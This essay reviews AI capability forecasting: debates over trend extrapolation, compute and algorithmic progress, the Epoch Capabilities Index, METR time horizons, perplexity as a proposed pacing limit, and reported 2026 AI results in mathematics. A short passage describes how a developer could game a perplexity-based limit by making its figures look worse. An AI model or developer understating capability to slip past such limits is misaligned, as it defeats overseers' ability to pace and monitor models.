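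Extrapolators can reply that forecasters have reasoned from the brain before, with mixed results. Sarma and colleagues recount that Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors gave a median date of about 2050 for AGI, while later analyses using similar models and newer trends put it around 2030. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude, and no one has shown that a system with as much computation as a brain would be as capable as one. Erdil's method also doesn't always give the more aggressive forecast. He gives at least a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, while 80,000 Hours gives a 40% chance of transformative AI within a few years, though these are different events. Epoch AI already treats its extrapolations as a minimum list of future abilities, which concedes much of Erdil's point about new abilities.

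### People and organisations as the limit

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, rejects the evolutionary part of Erdil's reasoning. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he argues that no one has tested the paradox and that it looks true only because of which tasks AI researchers study. Researchers ignore the many tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as judging how bright a picture is, because they find them dull. They also mostly avoid tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices, because they consider them hopeless. The remaining tasks are the ones on which people and computers differ, so they fit the paradox.

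Narayanan also doubts that abstract reasoning is a separate skill that a model could acquire without common sense. A chess program can play millions of games and get each result immediately, but no one can give a model immediate and accurate verdicts on millions of legal arguments. In medicine, a model is limited to what people have found out so far. He therefore thinks superhuman reasoning in open-ended fields may be a myth. But he doesn't assume that robots will come late either. Computer vision was once the standard example of a task that was hard for computers, until a breakthrough around 2012 that used ideas from the 1980s.

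The main argument of *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) doesn't depend on predicting abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and people deciding to use those products. Each has its own speed limit, so they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Factories took about 40 years to replace steam power with electric power, and Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which changed society a great deal.

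Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan developed this into a broader position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November 2026. They sort views of AI by whether people take seriously its power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the obstacles to that transformation. The three researchers take both seriously. Many AI company leaders and some of the industry's fiercest critics take only the power seriously, while people who defend existing professions and rules often take only the obstacles seriously.

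Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan use medicine as an example. One person expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and another answers that clinical trials take years however fast AI finds new drugs. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan agree with the second person but also want to ask whether regulators could make trials faster, for instance by replacing some tests with computer simulations. The length of the delay therefore depends partly on what regulators choose to do.

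They also claim that there is a "growing chasm" between models' abilities on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. If so, the trend lines may track the tasks on which models improve fastest, since tasks that a program can score suit both benchmarks and reinforcement learning. In the group's first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the technology has changed more than their view of society. In June 2024, according to their list of essays, *At a glance*, they published an essay subtitled "Scaling will run out. The question is when." In April 2025 they called superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent and rejected scenarios of very sudden progress. In September 2025 they wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself,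 because many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the systems.

By July 2026 Narayanan was more cautious. In a conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he said the framework was right unless there was a discontinuity, for example from recursive self-improvement (AI that automates AI research). He still denied that any laboratory result would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November 2026 he, Kapoor and Bommasani wrote that they expected abilities to keep improving quickly. They now plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement and test whether it would lead to broad superintelligence, and they say institutions need serious reform. In a 2026 interview with the magazine Persuasion, Narayanan again gave the timescale for social change as "decades, not months or years".

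Much of this is compatible with trend-based forecasts of when an ability will first exist. But the speed of adoption matters a lot for other claims, such as the 80,000 Hours extrapolation of AI revenue to $10 trillion. Sarma and colleagues collect arguments that adoption could be fast: ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, competition pushes companies to adopt quickly, and a sufficiently able system might help remove the obstacles to its own use.

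There is evidence that AI's effects have been slow, but it comes from much weaker models. In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. A Danish study found minimal effects on the labour market up to early 2024. Extrapolators answer that a lag is to be expected, since electricity also took time to transform the economy. The programmers' mistake also shows that users' own reports can be an unreliable measure of AI's usefulness.

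The slowness of organisations offers little protection against a person who can use a model alone. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that people who want to misuse highly capable models will have access to them, so they want stronger defences for likely targets and a society better able to recover from harm.

### What scale might not supply

LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, objects to the technology itself. According to Sarma and colleagues, he argues that models that write by predicting one token at a time are fundamentally incapable of human-level intelligence, because they have no model of how the world works, no grounding in the senses and no capacity to plan. In 2022 he proposed an alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, which would learn abstract representations of the world by observing it. He still expects human-level AI, and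 wrote in October 2024 that reaching it "will take several years if not a decade", and perhaps much longer. The early part of that range overlaps with extrapolators' forecasts.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is more pessimistic than LeCun, whose alternative is still a form of deep learning. Marcus doubts how far deep learning of any kind can go, and in March 2022 he wrote an essay titled *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*.

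The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing models with children. Henry Farrell, a political scientist who has written with her, explains their view in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* Children learn how an unfamiliar and changing world works by acting in it, while a language model has only the text that other people have written. Gopnik's group therefore compares the model to a library or the printing press and expects it to be poor at useful innovation. People who share this view strongly doubt that more computation and data will produce AI that acts as a true agent.

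A stronger version of the objection applies to the use of AI in AI research. If progress needs a new kind of model, and current models can't make the conceptual leap to invent it, people will have to invent it, however many copies of a model a developer runs. That would remove the acceleration 80,000 Hours relies on, though models could still speed up the routine parts of research.

Extrapolators reply that scaling laws have held over many orders of magnitude and that no one has given a principled reason for them to fail at a particular size. They add that the same basic design has learned subjects ranging from medicine to programming. Events since 2022 have mostly supported them. If Marcus's title was a forecast that progress was about to stall, it was wrong. GPT-4 came out a year later, and by September 2026 models had nearly solved FrontierMath. Models that complete three-hour programming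 tasks 80% of the time must be able to plan in some useful sense. A model that solves an open problem in mathematics can't have copied the answer from its training text, which counts against the claim that such systems can't innovate. It is weaker evidence against the claim that they need contact with the world, because mathematics requires none.

The critics could answer that developers did more than scale up. Developers also added reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and tools, so perhaps text prediction was missing something and these additions supplied part of it. Extrapolators can accept this, because their trend lines for ability already span several changes of method and they expect more such changes. Erdil agrees with LeCun that current algorithms are worse than the brain's in many domains, but still concludes that human-level AI could come soon.

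Both sides expect benchmark scores to rise, so higher scores won't show which side is right. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching whether models from training runs that cost $10 billion or more can handle unfamiliar kinds of problem, reason about causes and carry out long, multi-step tasks. No one yet has a reliable way to tell real generalisation from a very skilful recombination of familiar examples.

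### Points in dispute

- Whether the trends will last. Marcus expects deep learning to hit a ceiling, and LeCun expects language models to fall short of human-level ability. Erdil and the STABL authors both expect rapid progress to continue, so a slowdown would count against them as well as against the extrapolators.
- Whether the trends measure ability. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that models in real research work manage much shorter tasks than the extrapolations imply, and that the gap is growing.
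- Whether progress spreads from one field to another. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert predicts that models will be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large numbers of AI chips. He doesn't expect this to make the models themselves very different in nature. Erdil expects progress to reach mathematics, science, software and art well before plumbing, while the STABL authors think a lack of real-world data could hold it back in some fields.
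- What the record shows. Benjamin Todd, who wrote the 80,000 Hours article, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that most forecasts made over the previous 18 months were too slow, including his own. Narayanan and Kapoor draw a different lesson from a 2021 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. They call his predictions about the technology eerily accurate, but say that those about its effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction.

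## Do the trends hold, and what do they measure?

Much of the evidence on whether the trends will last and whether they measure ability emerged in 2026. Measured ability rose faster that year. But Anthropic revealed that it had trained most of its 2026 models with less computation than outsiders had assumed, and at OpenAI, loss and ability improved at quite different rates.

### Computation, money, data and electricity

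Epoch AI projected a 10²⁹ FLOP training run in 2030. On the trends of 2025, the machines for it would cost more than $100 billion and draw gigawatts of power. The largest cluster of 2020 would have needed over 3,000 years to do the same work. Epoch AI thought developers could afford this if their revenue kept growing as it had. It expected public human-written text to last until at least 2027, and it thought electricity was unlikely to hold training back before 2028. After that, suppliers could add solar panels with batteries, or gas generators that bypass the grid, and developers could spread one training run across several sites.

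It is too early to test the forecasts for text and electricity, but the supply of chips has kept pace. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, or about fivefold a year. Some of that growth was a one-off gain, because chipmakers could switch existing factories from making graphics chips for video games to making AI chips.

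The trend in the size of individual training runs is more doubtful. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that developers normally keep secret in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to a Chinese news report on the figures, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. These models include some that advanced the state of the art.

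To reach 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 at four- to fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs would need about 2 to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026. Most Claude models used less. The comparison is not quite fair, because Epoch AI projects the largest run in the whole field and Kaplan was describing most of one company's models. A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. But Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, so moving computation to that later stage of training does not explain why most of its models used less.

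Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one training run. He still calls computation perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. His colleague Sam McCandlish adds that progress could speed up without larger runs as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

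This is hard to reconcile with forecasts based on compute. Genewein and colleagues' figures imply that if a developer's training runs stopped growing, its effective compute would grow only threefold a year instead of elevenfold, and its models should improve more slowly. Anthropic's models have instead improved faster. Either its runs kept growing from a lower starting point, or its algorithms improved by much more than threefold a year, or ability depends on something that effective compute leaves out.

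A forecaster can respond by giving algorithms more weight, but algorithmic progress is much harder to observe than computation. Outsiders can estimate how many chips a company has bought and how much power its buildings draw, but only the company knows how much its training methods have improved. Epoch AI had expected better algorithms to encourage developers to use more computation, and that may still be true if the extra computation goes into experiments rather than the final training run.

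Epoch AI's forecasts of ability were too cautious, at least in mathematics. It expected models in 2030 to help mathematicians turn proof sketches into formal proofs, but by late 2026 models were solving open problems themselves. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes how one model answered question after question that he and his colleagues had long thought about. Models progressed this quickly even though many of the training runs were smaller than Epoch's projection implied.

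### One scale for many tests

No single test can show whether progress is steady, because every test has a minimum and a maximum score. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing, and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. GPT-4 then reached 86.4%, GPT-4o 88.7% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. The small gains after GPT-4 reflect the limits of the exam and are little evidence of how much the models improved.

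The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining many tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise around that point. It is steep if the questions are similarly hard and gentle if they range from easy to very hard.

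Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. A program then adjusted every ability, difficulty and slope until the predicted scores came as close as possible to the real ones. Models with scores on several benchmarks make it possible to put those benchmarks on one scale, so an old model and a new one can have comparable ratings even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

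The formula uses only the gap between ability and difficulty, so adding the same amount to both would leave every prediction unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, to 0 and its slope to 1. The public ECI uses the same method with rescaled numbers.

The formula also explains why steady progress can look uneven. Suppose ability grows by 0.5 units a year, and two tests have the same slope, 4, but difficulties of 1.5 and 2.5.

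| Year | Ability | Score on the easier test | Score on the harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 98% | 50% |
| 4 | 3.0 | 99.8% | 88% |
| 5 | 3.5 | almost 100% | 98% |

Ability grew at the same rate throughout, but someone who saw only the easier test would conclude that progress had stalled after year 2. On the harder test, extending a straight line through the first two scores would give less than 10% for year 4, when the true score is 88%.

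On the real data, the ability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The fitting program used no data on release dates or computation, so the straight line is not built in. The shape of the S-curve is an assumption, though, and a different shape would change the distances between models. Growth that looks steady on this scale might then look faster or slower.

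Later data show a steeper trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, after which the best score rose almost twice as fast as in the two years before. Epoch AI later estimated the pace since September 2024 at about 14 points a year on the public scale. In November 2026 it scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, above the previous high of 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 scored 20 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released a year earlier.

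The 20-point rise is better evidence of acceleration than the five-point record because individual scores are imprecise. Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro ran from 151.5 to 158.4.

METR investigated the same question inside Anthropic. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the speedup to AI's contribution to research. The public models alone are also consistent with a single jump in ability, with the Mythos model, and growth at the old rate otherwise. Anthropic's unreleased models make that explanation harder to defend.

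According to Kaplan's post, Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on Anthropic's own version of the index, and the company's best internal model of November 2026 scores 186.3. Notes by hugobowne in *Epoch AI* explain that these scores are not on the public scale, because Anthropic's version relies mostly on the company's private benchmarks. But the gap of 6.9 points is larger than the gain from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. A trend line through public releases therefore lags some months behind the models developers already have.

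A single number also leaves out models' different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their ratings predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that used images, where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted. The index works as a summary only to the extent that abilities in different fields rise together.

### Ability in hours of human work

An ECI score has no everyday meaning, and METR's time horizon tries to supply one. METR assembled 170 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The shortest are small office chores for programmers, which Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes as taking a person half a minute at most. The longest include open-ended research problems that keep an expert busy for about eight hours. METR timed skilled people on the tasks,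 ran the models on them, and fitted a curve for each model:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs, p is the chance that the model succeeds, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is one hour and β is 1, with natural logarithms, the model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a reported horizon means little without its success rate. The horizon measures how long tasks take a person, and the model may finish a one-hour task in minutes.

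METR then plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date. The points lay close to a straight line, which means the horizon grew exponentially. The doubling times of seven months and, since 2024, about four months come from the slope of that line. Understanding AI reported in April 2026 that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours at 50% success.

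METR's estimates for the most capable models have become very uncertain. Its interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a factor of 13, which is nearly four doublings or about 15 months of progress at the recent pace. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and it has few tasks hard enough for the best models. In the title of a November 2026 update, METR described the relevant abilities as "getting harder to measure".

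The ECI gives some independent support. Ho and colleagues fitted a conversion from ability to horizon on about 60% of the models with known horizons, then checked it on the rest. Ability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. By that conversion, a rise of 0.55 units a year in ability means the horizon doubles about every four months. So neither trend is likely to be an accident of one group's tests. But both measures favour tasks that a program can mark, so they could agree and still overstate how well models do ordinary work.

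Naam found a gap between benchmarks and real research work. Inside OpenAI, the length of the tasks that models completed with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implied. Four months is a short period, and Anthropic has not released comparable data, but this is the most direct test so far of whether the trend carries over to real work.

### An S-curve through the same points

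Exponential growth and an S-curve look almost identical until the S-curve begins to bend. METR had considered an S-curve and concluded that any bend was far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani disagreed in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026). They fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and put the turning point, after which growth slows, at 6 June 2025.

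Ge and colleagues' S-curve fitted well, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential, which makes its typical error about 3.5 times smaller. But the comparison is biased towards the S-curve, because Ge and colleagues chose it to minimise this error, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Being wrong by half counts equally for a two-second horizon and a two-hour one on a logarithmic scale, whereas the size of the error on an ordinary scale depends almost entirely on the last few models. The S-curve also has an extra adjustable number, and Ge and colleagues tested it on the same 15 models they had fitted it to. They acknowledge that the errors are not directly comparable.

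Ge and colleagues also offered a reason to expect a slowdown. In a second version of their model, a system's horizon depends on the strength of its base model multiplied by a factor for reasoning, and each follows its own S-curve. Because the two are multiplied, a new technology in its steep phase can keep the horizon growing after an older one has levelled off. They proved that, in a simplified case with any number of technologies, growth is exponential at first, weakens as one technology after another passes its turning point, and stops after the last. From their fit, they estimated the turning point at 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

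Later measurements count heavily against the simple S-curve, which levels off at twice its height at the turning point. OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 came out just before and just after the turning point of 6 June 2025, and Ho and colleagues' conversion gives both a horizon of about 108 minutes. That implies a ceiling of around three and a half hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than three times that ceiling, and even the low end of its interval is five hours.

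The two-part version did better for a while. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's base models improved very little between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2, so most of the gains in those years came from reasoning and other later training. But in 2026 OpenAI's base models began improving faster than at any time since GPT-3.5. Overall progress also hadn't visibly slowed by November, five months after the predicted turning point for reasoning.

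Ge and colleagues had said that continued exponential growth was plausible and that they wanted to show how fragile the forecasts were. They have a good case for that fragility. Fifteen data points could not show whether the curve was about to flatten, and growth stayed exponential because developers found further improvements.

### Gaps in the record

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tried to forecast AI milestones from public data and concluded that the data would not support it. He collected records on a sample of 62 models up to 12 August 2026. Of these, 27 were closed and 35 were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters.

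Forecasting ability from computation requires models for which both are known. Costa had computation estimates for 43 models and METR horizons for 26, but only seven models had both. METR had measured none of the open-weight models in the sample, and 19 of the 27 closed models had no computation estimate, including every closed model from 2026. A forecaster can't treat these gaps as random, because companies choose what to disclose. Outsiders' estimates can also be wrong. According to Kaplan, their estimates for Claude models had tended to be too high.

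METR has also changed its test, replacing version 1.0 of its time-horizon measure with version 1.1. Costa compared the seven models that have results on both. On a logarithmic scale, differences between models were about 21% larger in the new version, with an interval of 2% to 39%. At that rate, a tenfold increase in horizon on the old version would appear as a sixteenfold increase on the new one. This difference is too small to reconcile the S-curve with the results. If o3 had the same horizon on both versions, the correction would lower Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about nine, and the bottom of its interval to just over four. But a forecaster who combines old and new results without a correction could mistake the change of test for faster progress.

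How a step on MMLU compares with a step on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, depends on how the scores are scaled. Costa compared six models with scores on both tests. A step on MMLU corresponded to 0.98 steps on MMLU-Pro using the same S-shaped function as the ECI, 1.31 using raw percentages, and 1.98 using logarithms. Six or seven shared models are too few to detect anything but large distortions. Costa estimates that researchers would need to run between 23 and 31 models on both versions to detect a 10% distortion reliably.

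The evidence also comes from very few sources. Of the 71 measurements in Costa's record, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. By a standard index of concentration, the record is as concentrated as if it came from fewer than two equally sized sources. An error in METR's tasks or human timings would affect most of the data, and adding more METR results would not reveal it. Costa wants forecasters to state which version of which test they are predicting, and how they have joined it to earlier ones. He does not conclude that forecasting is impossible.

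### Loss as a yardstick

In November 2026, Pachocki argued that developers should instead track progress by perplexity, which expresses the loss as a number of equally likely choices. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss.

Perplexity has advantages over benchmarks. Developers can use it to compare models many years apart on the same text, and to measure a base model before any reinforcement learning. Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761, while a model that OpenAI had not released by November 2026 scored 0.732. He proposed that developers agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models better.

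*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes the faster fall mainly to long-term research and investment in computation, with a smaller contribution from AI itself.

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up its base models for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as bringing together the results of two years of research. If so, part of the fall was OpenAI catching up, and extending it for several years would produce a badly wrong forecast. The measurements are also in doubt. As thezvi notes, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict,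 so an uncorrected change could have hidden some earlier progress and made the later acceleration look larger, though it would not explain the fall in 2026.

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, and he published Anthropic's losses in response. He objects to using loss as a limit mainly because it misses what reinforcement learning adds. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had nearly the same loss, about 0.90, but 机器之心 reports that they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

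Even among recent Claude models, the relation between loss and ability is loose. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the loss fell by 0.002 and the ability score rose by 4.7 points. From Fable 5.2 to the internal model of November, the loss fell six times as much, by 0.012, but the score rose by only 6.9 points. Fable 5.2's loss is 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra's is 0.761, but the two companies measure loss on different texts, so these figures don't show which model predicts better.

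A developer could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to a letter that occurs in the test. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Kaplan adds that customers don't pay for low loss, so a developer could make its figure look worse at almost no cost. To look worse on ability tests, it would have to sell a worse product or lie. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit as part of a wider agreement, though they think today's base models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

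Pachocki had acknowledged several of these problems, including the effect of reasoning, the difficulty of comparing companies and the lack of a direct link to useful tasks. The lack of a direct link between loss and ability matters most to forecasters. METR found that the ECI had not accelerated nearly as much as OpenAI's loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has since offered the hypothesis that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. If it is right, forecasters need to predict both how well models will predict text and how well they will use long reasoning.

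Pachocki expects a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 to bring further transformative abilities. OpenAI's unreleased model was 2.5 to 4 months away from that range at the pace since February 2026, or 1.5 to 2.5 years away at the earlier pace. He writes that he does not know what the new abilities will be, and that developers may not yet be testing for them.

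## Does progress reach every domain?

Most of the tests behind the ability trends cover programming, mathematics and science questions. A rising index therefore can't show whether models are improving everywhere or only in the fields that developers find easy to test. Results from 2026 allow a rougher check of individual fields, though the people that models are compared against differ from field to field.

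### Mathematics

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the prime numbers to the zeta function, a function of complex numbers. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the function's zeros, apart from a well-understood set of exceptions, have a real part of exactly one half. The closer the real parts of these zeros are to one half, the more accurately mathematicians can estimate how many primes are below a number x. If the hypothesis is true, the error of the standard estimate is at most about √x.

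On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) explain in *On mass-produced math* that this limits the error in estimating the number of primes up to x to roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10¹⁶, the limit is about 10¹⁴, while the number of primes is 2.8 × 10¹⁴. The full Riemann hypothesis lowers the limit to about 10⁸. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the full hypothesis.

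*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes at length from Alpöge's four-page note on who did what. The proof builds on Stepanov's argument for an analogous problem about function fields, which behave like ordinary numbers but are built from polynomials. Stepanov's argument relies on functions that vanish several times over at the same point. Derivatives can detect this in polynomials, but whole numbers have no derivative. Alpöge had seen two different ideas work together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the matching setting in the full problem. There they looked at chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, with each lift imitating one repeated zero. Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts for a sum over the whole numbers up to X, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand lifts.

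The work took about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge wrote that Claude far outpaced him near the end, and IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that he acknowledged he had a limited mastery of some of the mathematics. But the Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, thinks Alpöge played a central role in choosing which ideas to explore. He compares the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. The proof is therefore evidence of what a model can do with an expert guide, and it is unclear how far Claude would have got alone.

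Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Within a day, Lean's users and the maintainers of Mathlib, its library of established mathematics, had certified it. They ran several independent checkers, and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of these come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument. The reviewers also had to make sure that the code didn't prove some easier statement. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the theorem matches the definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib. The proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions closely related to the zeta function.

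A person may also have been close to a proof. On the same day, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete manuscript of about 940 pages that takes a completely different approach. He had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. He says it is unfit for submission, though his former thesis adviser finds it credible.

OpenAI's October release is better evidence of what models can do without close guidance. The company gave its agents about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, or 9%. It classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Within four days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. The average result took as much computation as running the company's public model for three hours, which Leech and colleagues price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much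 as the successful ones, each result cost about eleven times that, which is still little compared with the cost of the decades of work specialists had put into many of these problems.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not released data on the problems its agents failed to solve, so outsiders can't tell whether the failures cluster in particular areas. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, had suggested in an interview with Epoch AI that AI's mathematical ability could stay uneven for a long time, and a 9% success rate is compatible with that.

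In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open math problems as resolved in the previous six months, by models alone or by people with a lot of help from them. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four. The ranking is based on how often papers mention a problem, so it measures fame more than difficulty. Only a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, which can be easier because one example settles the question. Counterexamples made up a quarter of human results over the past decade.

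The appropriate human comparison for AI in mathematics changed within months. In The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026), Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London compares the best models to a solid PhD student who never tires. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, says that GPT-5.6 Pro twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on. By December, the models' results on famous problems could be compared only with those of the whole profession.

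That comparison covers only the part of mathematics that involves settling questions someone has already stated. Mathematicians also invent concepts and decide which questions are worth asking. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the Riemann proof, told Hindustan Times that mathematicians know the proof is correct but don't know what it is. James Maynard of the University of Oxford thinks it is too early to say how much of the proof is new theory and how much is existing technique. In Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”* (2026), a mathematician with 45 years' experience doubts that current models could have invented compressed sensing, the mathematics behind faster MRI scans, because it depended on asking the right questions.

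One small piece of evidence points the other way. In August, an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but found a different result about the zeta function, which it offered to write up. Anthropic describes the result as an unintended by-product of the original request.

### Programming and AI research

Computers can check much of a programmer's work too, including proofs written in Lean. In 2024 Buzzard started a multi-year community effort to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely on its own, produced the first complete version in 11 days. It wrote 13 million lines of code and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

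Code like this is correct but badly written. Alpöge called the code for the Riemann proof "full of garbage", and Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that it soon shrank from 17 million lines to 300,000, with one version as short as 76,000. Lean tests only whether an argument is valid, so it had no effect on how long or clear the code was. A software company would care about length and clarity because its programmers have to maintain the code for years.

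The feedback loop in the 80,000 Hours forecast depends on how well models do AI research, and three studies from 2026 seem to disagree about that. Jaffe and Sherburn, in *TasteVal*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended research tasks. The model designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions from the results. It used computation in its experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, so at that rate they would have matched the best experts less than four months earlier.

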